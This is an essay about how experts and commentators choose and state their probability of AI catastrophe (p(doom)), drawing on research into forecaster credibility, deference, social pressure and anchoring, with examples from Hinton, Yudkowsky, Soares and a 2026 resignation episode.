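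Giving a range may also help. In later experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, they were more likely to choose the adviser's when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Dario Amodei's "10 to 25 percent" could therefore be at least as persuasive as a single number.

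These results explain how a middle-range estimate can sound authoritative, but they do not favour 15 percent over other numbers. One of the 2018 studies found that people liked uncertain advice more, relative to certain advice, when the stated probability was larger. If that carries over, listeners should prefer a forecaster who puts the chance of survival at 99 percent to one who puts it at 85. The participants also had to pick a winner, and an adviser who said 57 percent was telling them which team to pick. Someone who hears that the chance of extinction is 15 percent has no such choice to make and may not know what to do with the number.

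Some listeners do seem to prefer moderation for its own sake. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) divided people by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, as the students in Price and Stone's experiments had. High scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, except in situations where an expert could reasonably be sure. The pattern appeared with financial advice, product performance and sports.

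This is the best experimental support for the idea that a calibration-minded audience rewards hedging. People who forecast as a hobby or work on AI safety are probably more reflective than average, and hardly anyone thinks the future of AI can be predicted with certainty. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, people who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, seemed to have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. Both findings may be right, since people can enjoy thinking and still accept a wrong first answer, but we can't safely assume that every intellectual audience likes hedging.

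Palmeira and Heath also found that an adviser who made several predictions looked more expert when the stated confidence varied from one to the next. Advisers could even look more expert with lower average confidence, provided the variation increased. A p(doom) given on its own shows listeners no variation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, and from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million, so readers can see that he doesn't give every danger the same estimate.

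### The wrong side of maybe

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described a common way of misjudging forecasters. If a meteorologist gives a 70 percent chance of rain and it stays dry, people say she was wrong. They treat any forecast above 50 percent as a yes and any below it as a no, so a forecaster looks foolish whenever the outcome falls on the "wrong side of maybe". But when a calibrated forecaster says 70 percent, the event should fail to happen three times in ten.

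In a class that Edge (2015) published, for example, Tetlock described how President Obama's advisers and intelligence officers gave probabilities from about 35 to 95 percent, with a median of about 75, that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. He was there, so the person who said 35 looks wrong and the person who said 95 looks right. But the outcome favours 95 over 35 only by a ratio of 0.95 to 0.35, or about 2.7, which is modest evidence about who judged better.

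An audience that judges a forecast by which side of 50 percent it falls on would give p(doom) forecasters a reason to stay below 50. If the century passes without a catastrophe, anyone who said 60 will look wrong and anyone who said 15 will look right. If there is a serious AI disaster that leaves most people alive, the person who said 15 can point out that she gave a warning, while the person who said 0.1 cannot. An estimate of 10 to 20 percent is therefore easy to defend in both cases. But 40 percent is also below 50, so a pessimist who only wanted to avoid looking wrong would not need to go as low as 20.

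Tetlock and Gardner pointed out that forecasters can also protect themselves with elastic phrases, such as "a serious possibility", which seem right whatever happens. A floor such as "at least 10 percent" is somewhat elastic too.

Tetlock's earlier work suggests that the media reward boldness. He collected forecasts from political experts over many years and found that those who weighed one consideration against another were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) but also less prominent (0.28). This style of thought accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in prominence. Tetlock thought the influence ran in both directions, because reporters like quotable experts and overconfident experts may seek out reporters.

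Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but that foxes clearly had the better average. He agreed with the interviewer that people mostly forget the hedgehogs' failures. If journalists also forget these failures when they choose sources on AI, they will quote people who are nearly certain more often than their numbers justify. Those people could still be right, since his averages come from political questions and don't show which expert is correct about AI.

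The few people the press cites as examples seem to fit this pattern. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) illustrates p(doom) with estimates from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hendrycks and Yudkowsky are above 80 percent, and none of the five has an estimate that lies wholly between 10 and 20 percent. The sample is tiny and Shendruk chose it to show the spread, but many readers first see p(doom) estimates in lists like this.

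### What rationalists and forecasters wrote down

Rationalists have written rules about confidence that warn against hedging as well as extreme claims. In his LessWrong essay *The Sin of Underconfidence* (2009), Yudkowsky warned that people who learn about overconfidence may correct for it too much. They know they are biased but not by how much, so they keep lowering their confidence and cannot tell whether they have overshot. By this standard, someone who believes the risk is 2 percent but says 10 out of modesty has made an error.

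Scott Alexander's *On Overconfidence* (2015) was aimed at people who dismiss AI risk by giving it a tiny probability. He argued that someone entitled to say "one in a million" should be able to make a million similar claims and be wrong only about once, which would take more than 2,700 years at one claim a day. The test is much easier for someone who says 1 percent, who can be wrong about once in a hundred claims. A sceptic who took his advice might move from 0.0001 percent to 1 percent and still be far below the 10 to 20 percent range.

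Karnofsky's rule against odds below 10 percent or above 90 is stricter, but it applies to the odds if very powerful AI arrives soon. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of that, and a 10 percent chance of a takeover if it happens, could follow the rule and still put the chance of a takeover by that route at 3 percent.

Contributors to rationalist forums have also criticised near-certain pessimism, calling estimates of 99 percent or more hubristic because they rest on theory that nobody has been able to test. One contributor, who admired Yudkowsky's intellect and had spent more than a hundred hours following his arguments, still thought Yudkowsky was too certain. This contributor urged Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute not to lead with near-certain doom, arguing that it sounds crazy to most people and could discredit the more modest case for caution. He suggested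 telling the public that experts are utterly divided, and thought a 50 percent chance of everyone dying would be alarming enough.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that its leaders are sure, and that it would be dishonest for them to say "we're really not sure." He added that the institute speaks for itself and has never claimed to represent a scientific consensus. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a speaker can report that other experts disagree without changing the number she gives.

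The same critics treat 50 percent, not 10 to 20 percent, as the humble answer. The contributor who objected to 99 percent also argued that a really humble estimate would be 50 percent, and that calling a low estimate humble seemed very wrong. Alexander's rule that a totally uncertain person should say 50 percent has the same implication. So if people in this community chose numbers purely to look humble, we should expect at least some to choose 50. Three people on the public list gave 50 percent, compared with six in the middle range. Humility could lead someone to 10 to 20 percent only if they already thought that catastrophe was unusual and that predicting it required strong evidence.

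### The number as a badge

Yudkowsky compared p(doom) to an astrological sign as part of a longer complaint about how people use the number. He had spent two decades asking people to stop trading guesses about when advanced AI would arrive, and he thought they had taken up p(doom) to fill the same psychological role. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his reasons. He argues that two people can give the same number with very different ideas of how things will go, that most people have no training in calibration and cannot express such a belief meaningfully, and that people who use the number to show who they are cannot think without pressure about the factual questions that should eventually lead to it.

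He proposed asking instead for the minimum policy that a person thinks would prevent extinction. Someone who says "a treaty that stops all large training runs" tells us much more about her view than someone who says "30 percent." But critics said that it was unclear whose policy he meant, and that no policy is certain to prevent extinction. A policy that cuts the risk to 1 percent might satisfy one person but not another, so they would need probabilities again.

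Another contributor to the *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* discussion described how people use p(doom) to judge each other. People with low estimates often say to ignore anyone whose number is too high, and people with high estimates say the same about anyone whose number is too low. Each group then hears mostly from people who already agree with it. Under the reputation model, there would be no single respected number, and speakers would move their estimates toward those of whichever group they wanted to join.

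Neel Nanda once refused to give an interviewer any number, though on another occasion he said at least 10 percent. He said he was not particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers falsely implies that they matter more than they do. Refusing protects a speaker from being labeled by her estimate, but listeners learn less about what she thinks.

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a post by someone whose own estimate is around 80 percent, argues that a quick number is still useful in conversations with people outside the community. If an employee of a leading AI company says less than 1 percent, the writer concludes that she probably does not know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways", and may explain the situation to her. If she says 80 percent, they can skip the arguments and discuss what someone in her job should do.

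This audience punishes a low estimate and treats a very high one as a sign of understanding. A sceptic who believes 0.5 percent and wants this audience to take her seriously has a reason to say something above 1 percent, though not necessarily as much as 10. Someone who believes 80 percent has no reason to hedge. The writer also admits to being uncalibrated on such questions, and says calibration is not interesting in these conversations because the number is only a way to start talking about reasons.

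The defence concedes much of Yudkowsky's complaint. It says that visible numbers can make people unwilling to hold or share unusual beliefs, and compares the result to a Keynesian beauty contest. Keynes imagined a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick, so each reader ignores her own taste and guesses at everyone else's. The writer replies that people would copy each other's views even without percentages. That seems right, but a percentage makes copying easier, because it is easier to tell whether two people both said 10 percent than whether their general attitudes to AI match.

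Both sides describe how listeners can use p(doom) to tell within seconds where a speaker stands, which will also tempt the speaker to choose a number based on how she wants to be seen.

### What insiders and outsiders heard in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought a typical insider's estimate to a huge audience. Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, posted his warning on X on 8 September 2026. He accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, and according to the L.A. Times he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly supported him and gave his own estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic still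 had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger's estimate was unremarkable among people who work on AI risk. Axios says that inside a company, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. But members of the public took it as a safety warning. They would refuse to fly on a new generation of planes if the manufacturer's head of safety gave it a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and Axios suggests that they heard Hubinger in much the same way. Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for other senators on the dangers of AI.

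The public understood the number. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Insiders call 10 percent moderate because they compare it with other people's estimates, which run up to 99 percent. The public compares it with the risks they accept from planes, drugs and power stations, which are far smaller.

Many people drew conclusions about Hubinger's motives instead of his judgement. His post came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and they treated it as either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The L.A. Times reports a related suspicion that the biggest AI companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would hold back new competitors. Neither charge fits the post easily, because telling the public that your employer cannot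 control its product seems unlikely to help sell its shares, and Axios notes that prominent figures had said similar things for years. But listeners who suspect a motive have no reason to treat the number as an honest forecast, however moderate it is.

Some journalists changed the claim when reporting it. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill everyone within ten years, which is much weaker than the original claim of more than 10 percent. Shendruk kept the 10 percent but shortened Hubinger's ten-year period to end in 2030, perhaps because Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade. A speaker who chooses a number for the impression it makes cannot be sure the audience will hear that number or its time limit.

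Shendruk objected to the percentage itself. She thought it sounded scientific, as if Hubinger knew something the rest of us do not, but called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and said listeners were trusting the expert's reputation. Hinton largely agrees. He told CNN in August 2026 that people who give such probabilities are making a wild guess, and Scribner quotes this right after giving Hinton's own estimate. In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, an adviser who expressed that much doubt about himself would have received lower ratings. Reporters still quote Hinton's number, probably because he has a Nobel Prize, while most advisers in experiments are strangers.

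The episode is also the clearest case of an alarming claim winning a large audience. The number of views on Coxon's post doesn't measure how many readers believed him, and we remember the post because it spread, while many other warnings did not. His success did not depend on an extreme probability. His most widely quoted claim, that AI could kill everyone, had no figure attached, and the number that caused the uproar was at the bottom of the middle range. Hedging down to 10 percent would therefore have done little to make a pessimist look moderate to the public. If people do choose such numbers to look careful, they are more likely trying to impress their colleagues.

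## Do people say a different number from the one their own reasoning gives?

Geoffrey Hinton says he does. In June 2024 he told an audience that he thought the risk from AI was above 50 percent, but that he gives 10 to 20 percent because other people think it is lower. The evidence about everyone else is weaker, consisting of anecdotes about how colleagues talk to politicians and inferences about what people would say in different company.

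### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton made the remark in a question session at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. After giving his own figure, he said, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He then said that a plausible figure, taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, was about 10 to 20 percent.

Readers often come across only one of these figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the higher one. Six months after the session, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gave the lower one as his estimate of the chance of extinction within three decades. The range was the same as in June, although the headline said he had shortened the odds.

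Hinton has not always given a number. In an earlier interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he joked that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent within 20 years. Fortune reports another interview in which he said that AI had developed even faster than he had expected. That should have raised his own estimate, yet his public figure has stayed at or near 10 to 20 percent. We would expect this if the figure mostly reflects other people's opinions, but also if he had settled on a safe answer and kept repeating it.

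The time limits probably don't explain the gap between Hinton's two figures. In the same month as the METR session, BNN Bloomberg (2024) quoted him as giving a 50-50 chance that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years. If catastrophe is at least 50 percent likely once that happens, and follows soon afterwards, the chance of one in roughly that period is at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent, which is still above the range he gives.

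Hinton may sincerely defer to other people. In that case his independent impression, the figure he reaches from the arguments alone, is above 50 percent, and his all-things-considered view is 10 to 20. Averaging could realistically produce that gap. If he averaged his own 50 percent with the answers of seven people whose mean was 10, he would get (50 + 7 × 10) ÷ 8 = 15 percent. He would need more optimists if he also counted Yudkowsky, whose confidence in doom he put at 99.999 percent earlier in the session. (*If Anyone Builds It* says this is wrong and that so much confidence would be insane.) With Yudkowsky at 100, Hinton would need twelve other people averaging 5 percent to get back to 15. Such people are easy to find, since 5 percent was the median answer among machine-learning researchers in 2023.

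He may instead still believe that the risk is above 50 percent, and choose a number that other people will accept. "I don't say that" describes a decision about what to say, and he introduced the higher figure with "I actually think". But few people have separate words for the two kinds of belief, and someone could naturally use "what I actually think" for an independent impression. When Hinton explained how he reached the lower figure, he also described a way of forming a belief. He therefore seems more likely to be deferring to other people's views. His advice to AI companies doesn't settle the matter, because he wants them to use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control, which would be sensible whether the risk is 15 or 50 percent.

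Hinton has said publicly that he has two estimates of the risk, and that other people's opinions explain the difference. Any claim that he was protecting his reputation is an inference.

### The case for deferring

If Hinton was deferring, he was following a rule that some philosophers defend, called conciliationism. It holds that when you disagree with an epistemic peer, someone as well placed as you are to judge the question, you should move toward their view. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for a strong version, in which your own conviction counts for no more than that of any one peer.

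Lewis imagines that Adam is 80 percent sure a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. They are equally good at identifying trees, and each has heard all of the other's reasons. An outsider who knows only this should say 60 percent, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60, because they have the same evidence and the right answer cannot depend on who is giving it.

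Adam might want to give his own reasons extra weight, since he finds the shape of the leaves so convincing. Lewis replies that Adam already took the leaves into account when he arrived at 80 percent, so he would be counting them twice.

Lewis adds that averaging cancels errors. If people's guesses scatter independently around the truth, the average of ten guesses has about a third of a single guess's typical error, and the average of 100 has about a tenth. Experts deserve more weight than peers. Lewis compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, so people who know an expert's estimate should not adjust it toward a layperson's.

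In practice, he advises finding the people most likely to know the answer and believing what they agree on, or having little confidence in any answer if they disagree. On AI catastrophe they disagree. The typical superforecaster's estimate is far below the middle range, and the typical existential-risk specialist's is above it. Machine-learning researchers' 2023 mean is inside the range, but their median is below it. Deference therefore leads to the middle range only for some choices of group and average.

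Deference can also raise an estimate. Lewis describes himself as "pretty Atheist", but he put the probability that God exists at about 10 percent, partly because some very careful thinkers are religious. A person who finds the idea of AI extinction absurd could reach several percent in the same way, without wanting to please people who worry about it.

By Lewis's standards, though, Hinton publishes the wrong number. Like Aird, Lewis thinks we should act on our all-things-considered view, but he would usually publish only the independent impression. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in public but says that if he were dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour. One reader, Claire Zabel, replied that stating both numbers is better still. She worried that praise of modesty would lead people to state only their all-things-considered view.

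### The case against deferring

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the idea that we should usually trust the majority, the academic mainstream or respected experts over our own reasoning. He accepts one of its foundations, the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's view, knows that the other knows, and so on. But he doesn't think it follows that ordinary people should defer, because they still have to use their own reasoning to work out who reasons well. He recommends judging other people's reliability and one's own by the same standards, and checking the results.

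He gives an example in which he should have deferred. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they have already spent and cannot recover. He wanted to write a careful script, and she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. The script took about two months and failed. He learned to give Salamon's judgement extra weight when they understood each other's reasons and still disagreed. He argues that a rule of trusting the person with the better record would have favoured him, since at the time he looked like the more experienced teacher of rationality. One reader objected that neither was an expert, and that a truly modest person would have asked an experienced teacher.

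Lewis agrees that deference has to start from some judgements of one's own. He compares it to relying on scientific instruments, which people first had to check against their senses and now trust more than their senses.

It is also doubtful that a person's number sums up all of her evidence. Lewis himself describes a case in which averaging fails. Someone flips two coins out of sight. You learn that one landed heads, a friend learns that the other did, and each of you says there is a 50 percent chance that both are heads. Averaging would keep you both at 50 percent, but once you hear each other's answers you should both say 100, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0. Lewis expects that a more exact rule would usually give about the same result as averaging. That is reasonable when people have already shared their reasons, as Adam and Beatrice had. If they have not, the average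 can be too moderate, as it was in Baron and colleagues' tournament data.

Yudkowsky also argues that whole professions can get things wrong because of bad incentives, so an outsider can sometimes know better. His examples include the Bank of Japan, whose policy he criticised. Lewis answers that a critic must show both that the experts are biased and that he is better. *Book review* (2017), a blogger's response to Yudkowsky's book, similarly says that people who claim to detect such failures ought to have decent evidence that they are above average. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues, according to *The Philosopher*, that other people may seem biased to you because you tend to discount your own biases.

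Defenders of modesty say that every crank also believes he has special insight. Yudkowsky replies that even if a crank could misuse an argument, others who use it may still be right. Similarly, he says, people who are dreaming usually don't realise it, but someone who is awake can still know that she is awake. Some of his readers were unconvinced, and one said he had had dreams so vivid that he took the vividness as proof he was awake.

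Yudkowsky suspects that much of modesty's appeal is emotional. People who aim above the normal range for people like them may look stupid if they fail, and staying within that range avoids the risk. This could affect p(doom) even in private. Someone who fears the embarrassment of an unusual opinion might sincerely talk herself down from 50 percent to 15, and neither she nor anyone else could easily distinguish this from careful deference.

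Lewis agrees with Yudkowsky's supporters that track records would help settle the argument, but they judge the same record differently. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record, which would count against modesty. Lewis saw "one big win", their early attention to AI, and little else. He thought their answers on other subjects, such as free will and decision theory, did not impress specialists. Someone who accepts Lewis's account could still give the group's views extra weight on AI, which would raise her p(doom).

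In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the last chapter of the book, Yudkowsky calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use either to correct a real problem tend to overcorrect. He would approve of how Hinton reached his two figures on one point, because Hinton worked out his own answer before he looked at anyone else's.

### What happens when people mix the two kinds of number

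Some philosophers think that a rational person must regard her own standards of judgement as among the most reliable. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, argues that people with limited abilities need not do so when they cooperate, as on a jury. But a jury gains from its size only if its members judge at least partly for themselves. If eleven jurors are each independently right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If ten of them copy the first, the verdict is unanimous but right only 60 percent of the time.

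The same thing can happen with p(doom). Suppose nine people have an independent impression of 10 percent and one has an impression of 50 percent, so the average is 14. If everyone reports a number halfway between their own impression and the average, the nine say 12 and the tenth says 32. The average is still 14, but the answers are half as far apart.

People who treat these reports as independent impressions will see much more agreement than there is. The standard deviation of the answers falls from 12 points to 6, so the average looks twice as precise. Actually doubling the precision would take independent answers from 40 people instead of ten.

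It gets worse if the ten people forget that these numbers already include some deference, and move halfway to the average again.

| What they report | Nine people | One person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impressions | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| After moving halfway once | 12% | 32% | 14% |
| After moving halfway twice | 13% | 23% | 14% |
| After moving halfway three times | 13.5% | 18.5% | 14% |

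After three rounds, everyone's answer is between 10 and 20 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI or tried to look good. The average of the original impressions determines where the answers converge.

The average changes if only some people defer. The answers of Hinton's seven acquaintances average 10 percent. With his independent impression of 50 percent, the average of all eight is 15 percent. If the others report their impressions and he reports 15 percent, the average of the reports is (70 + 15) ÷ 8, or about 10.6 percent. This average leaves out most of his own judgement, because his answer mainly repeats what the other seven have said. Anyone who then defers to Hinton as an expert on neural networks is mostly deferring to his acquaintances.

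In simulations he had not yet published, a reader of Lewis's essay found that deferring to others can be good for each person but bad for the group. In his model, people guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining what they see with the average of earlier guesses. Individual guesses were most accurate, except perhaps over very long sequences, when people based about 78 percent of their guess on that average. But the more people deferred, the more slowly the group approached the true weight. He warned that the results depend on his assumptions, but they suggest why a group of sensible people might defer too much, since each person gains by deferring but makes everyone who comes later worse off.

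We can't tell how many p(doom) estimates include some deference, because speakers rarely say. An answer that looks independent on a list may have begun as agreement with someone else. Jan Leike's range of 10 to 90 percent is an example. *If Anyone Builds It* reproduces the exchange. The interviewer guessed that his own number was between 10 and 90 percent, and Leike then said that he would probably give the same range. Leike may have thought so already, but we can't tell from the transcript.

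### Do pessimists lose their nerve?

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares accuses people who understand the dangers of AI, especially those who work on policy, of being too cowardly to say what they believe. By cowardice he means leaving out the real worry, rather than expressing it politely. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried much more about AI improving itself and wiping us out, which he thought could begin within three years.

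The story is anecdotal, and Soares says he can't share all the details of such dinners. It is also about which danger people mention, not the probability they give. As support, he cites the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But he admits most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, so the praise comes from a selected sample of the people they approached.

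His other main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction. The governor vetoed the bill, and one drafter concluded from this that it should have been weaker, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He concedes that the veto doesn't show which of them was right.

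Soares came closer to discussing p(doom) in his replies to readers. He said the community gets lost in disputes over whether the chance of AI killing us is more than 90 percent or "only" about 25. Suppose an official asks someone who leans toward 90 what she thinks. If she fears looking overconfident to those who say 25, she may give a "wobbly" answer and leave out both groups' belief that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

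Soares called this a hypothesised effect, and it is his inference about other people's motives. Even if he is right, a speaker who wavers between 25 and 90 percent is still above the 10 to 20 percent range. He was also complaining about vagueness, since such a person may give no number at all.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that the effect was large. He said, without being certain, that he knew nobody who held back their convictions from officials for this reason. He thought a much bigger problem was that many AI safety people work for AI companies. Another reader found his experience very hard to believe, saying that people rarely speak their minds when the stakes are high. A third pointed out that Shlegeris might know people who are timid for other reasons. Soares said he had often seen people give officials uncertain answers when they could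 have confidently called the situation reckless. He and Shlegeris were relying on their own impressions of different conversations, and neither had counted cases.

One participant explained why someone who thinks doom is 25 percent likely might sincerely hold back from campaigning to stop AI. At that probability, there are many possible futures in which such a campaign makes things worse. He compared this loosely to the Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's rule had to end. They had a point, but much depended on how it ended. Another participant thought that many people wish AI development would stop but don't tell outsiders, because they fear a badly designed halt.

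Shlegeris agreed with Soares that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns, but warned against treating contested claims as obvious. Listeners may then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is an ideologue, and may feel unable to ask for reasons. He tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, for example that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to believe than that AI systems might want to take our stuff. He added that someone had criticised one of his talks for presenting strange beliefs as obvious. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find a claim obvious, and that he mainly wanted people to say that the situation is reckless.

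Soares also objected to the argument that AI is worth worrying about even if the chance of disaster is very small. He thinks people who believe the danger is substantial use it because it sounds modest, and do a lot of damage by doing so. Other readers agreed that the argument backfires, since the public often hears warnings about tiny chances of huge disasters and has learned to ignore them. But Soares went too far in saying that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the chance is really small. One reader remembered the researcher Quintin Pope's p(doom) as about 1 percent, and another said he had met educated sceptics at or below that figure.

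### Toning it down in both directions

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the possibility that sceptics shade their statements too. It began with Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before Soares and later worked at Open Philanthropy. He was responding to a suggestion that some people avoid saying superintelligence will kill everyone largely because of what one can say "in polite company". They say instead that the outcome is hard to predict, but that the chance of it killing everyone is worryingly high. Muehlhauser urged people who believe the blunter claim to argue for it loudly and repeatedly.

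A commenter called titotal replied that social pressure also pushes stated estimates up. He described massive pressure in effective altruist circles to take the arguments for doom seriously, and thought that people who secretly suspect it is all nonsense often say the same diplomatic sentence about a worryingly high chance. If he is right, a listener cannot tell from that sentence whether the speaker privately believes the chance is 90 percent or close to zero.

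Another commenter saw no contradiction, since sceptics could tone down their views inside the movement while believers tone down theirs outside it. Linch, another participant, thought that people at both ends of any debate feel pressure to moderate. If most people in a group favour a $15 minimum wage, those who want $0 and those who want $40 will both hesitate to speak. As in the reputation model, this pressure draws statements toward whatever number the group already respects.

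One commenter who leans toward scepticism said that nobody had maligned or censored him much, though people had largely ignored his arguments. Linch replied that the commenter's estimates were fairly close to the median, and that titotal and Vasco Grilo were the real outliers. Grilo then put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in a million, roughly his own chance of dying from a lightning strike in that time. He evidently felt free to post that estimate, but we can learn little about people who keep quiet from the outliers who post openly.

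Nobody in the discussion admitted to changing their own number. Titotal's claim about secret sceptics is an inference, and the commenter who felt little pressure was describing his own experience. There is some direct evidence of the pressure. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, in 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of doom at 70 percent and called people who put it below about 20 percent "very unreasonable".

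Grilo suggested asking people with very high estimates whether they were borrowing money, since they might not expect to have to repay it. Another participant answered that no available loan lets a person profit much from expecting doom, because anyone who spends the money must still repay it if the world survives. But Kokotajlo had said that his expectations were why his family hadn't paid off its student debt, and why he had bought a car on credit with the longest repayment period he could get. These decisions involved small sums and cost him little, but they fit his stated estimate and suggest that he did not choose the number only for effect.

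## How far do people anchor on numbers that others have published?

Published numbers can greatly change the estimates of people who have never thought about the chance of human extinction, but they seem to have little effect on people who already hold an estimate. In one survey, the public's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 600,000 times lower after they read the odds of some rare events. Few participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament changed their minds, although they spent four months reading each other's forecasts and arguments.

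Hinton deferred to others deliberately, but someone who anchors on a number doesn't notice its influence and will sincerely report the result as her own opinion.

### A number from a wheel

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous with an experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

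The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so about 36 percent of the difference carried over. If p(doom) worked the same way, hearing 10 percent first instead of 80 percent would lower a person's answer by about 25 points. The effect is probably smaller for anyone who has thought about AI, since few of the participants can have had any prior view about African membership of the UN.

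Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it too little. Other psychologists later argued that considering a number brings to mind facts that support it. If so, someone who wonders whether the chance of AI catastrophe is about 10 percent may think mainly of reasons for moderate concern, and then find 10 percent convincing.

Later researchers have repeated the basic result many times. In the Many Labs project (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues tested 13 psychological effects on more than 6,000 people, and all four of their anchoring questions produced large effects. For example, people who read that the distance from San Francisco to New York is more than 1,500 miles gave lower estimates than people who read that it is less than 6,000 miles. Some of this effect may be sensible inference, because both statements are true and the experimenters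 chose to mention them.

Other versions of anchoring have replicated less well. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated an experiment on how much money people want for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much weaker effect than the original. David Shanks and colleagues (2020) found little sign that incidental numbers, such as one in a product's name, affect people's estimates of prices. Anchoring seems most reliable when people consider the number as a possible answer to the question they are answering, as they do with a published p(doom).

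But a listener has some reason to take account of what Hinton says about neural networks, and none to defer to a number from a wheel. If her estimate moves toward his, the cause could be anchoring, sensible deference or a mixture of the two.

### Seeing everyone's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders it had in a given year. The students answered each question five times in a row and earned more for accurate answers. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on some questions, every member's answers on others, and nothing about the rest of the group on the remainder.

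When the students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

Simon Farrell objected the same year that individual students had become more accurate. Both claims can be true. Suppose the right answer is 200 and three people guess 100, 200 and 450. Their average is 250, and they miss by about 117 on average. After seeing each other's guesses, they say 200, 250 and 300. They now miss by only 50 on average, but the group's average is still 250, so someone who relies on it is no better off.

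Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that a group's average guess can also become more accurate when people see each other's guesses. People whose first guesses were accurate tended to revise them less, which pulled the average toward the truth. This happened when everyone had about the same influence. When everyone saw one central person's guess, the average moved toward that guess, which helped only if the truth lay in the same direction.

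Public discussion of p(doom) looks more like the second arrangement, because a few people's numbers reach everyone. We also don't know whether the people with the most accurate estimates hold to them most firmly. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both seem very unlikely to change their minds, and at least one of them is badly wrong.

### Four months of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a test of peer influence on extinction estimates. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts in one of those fields or in existential risk generally. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters'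 skill would produce a consensus.

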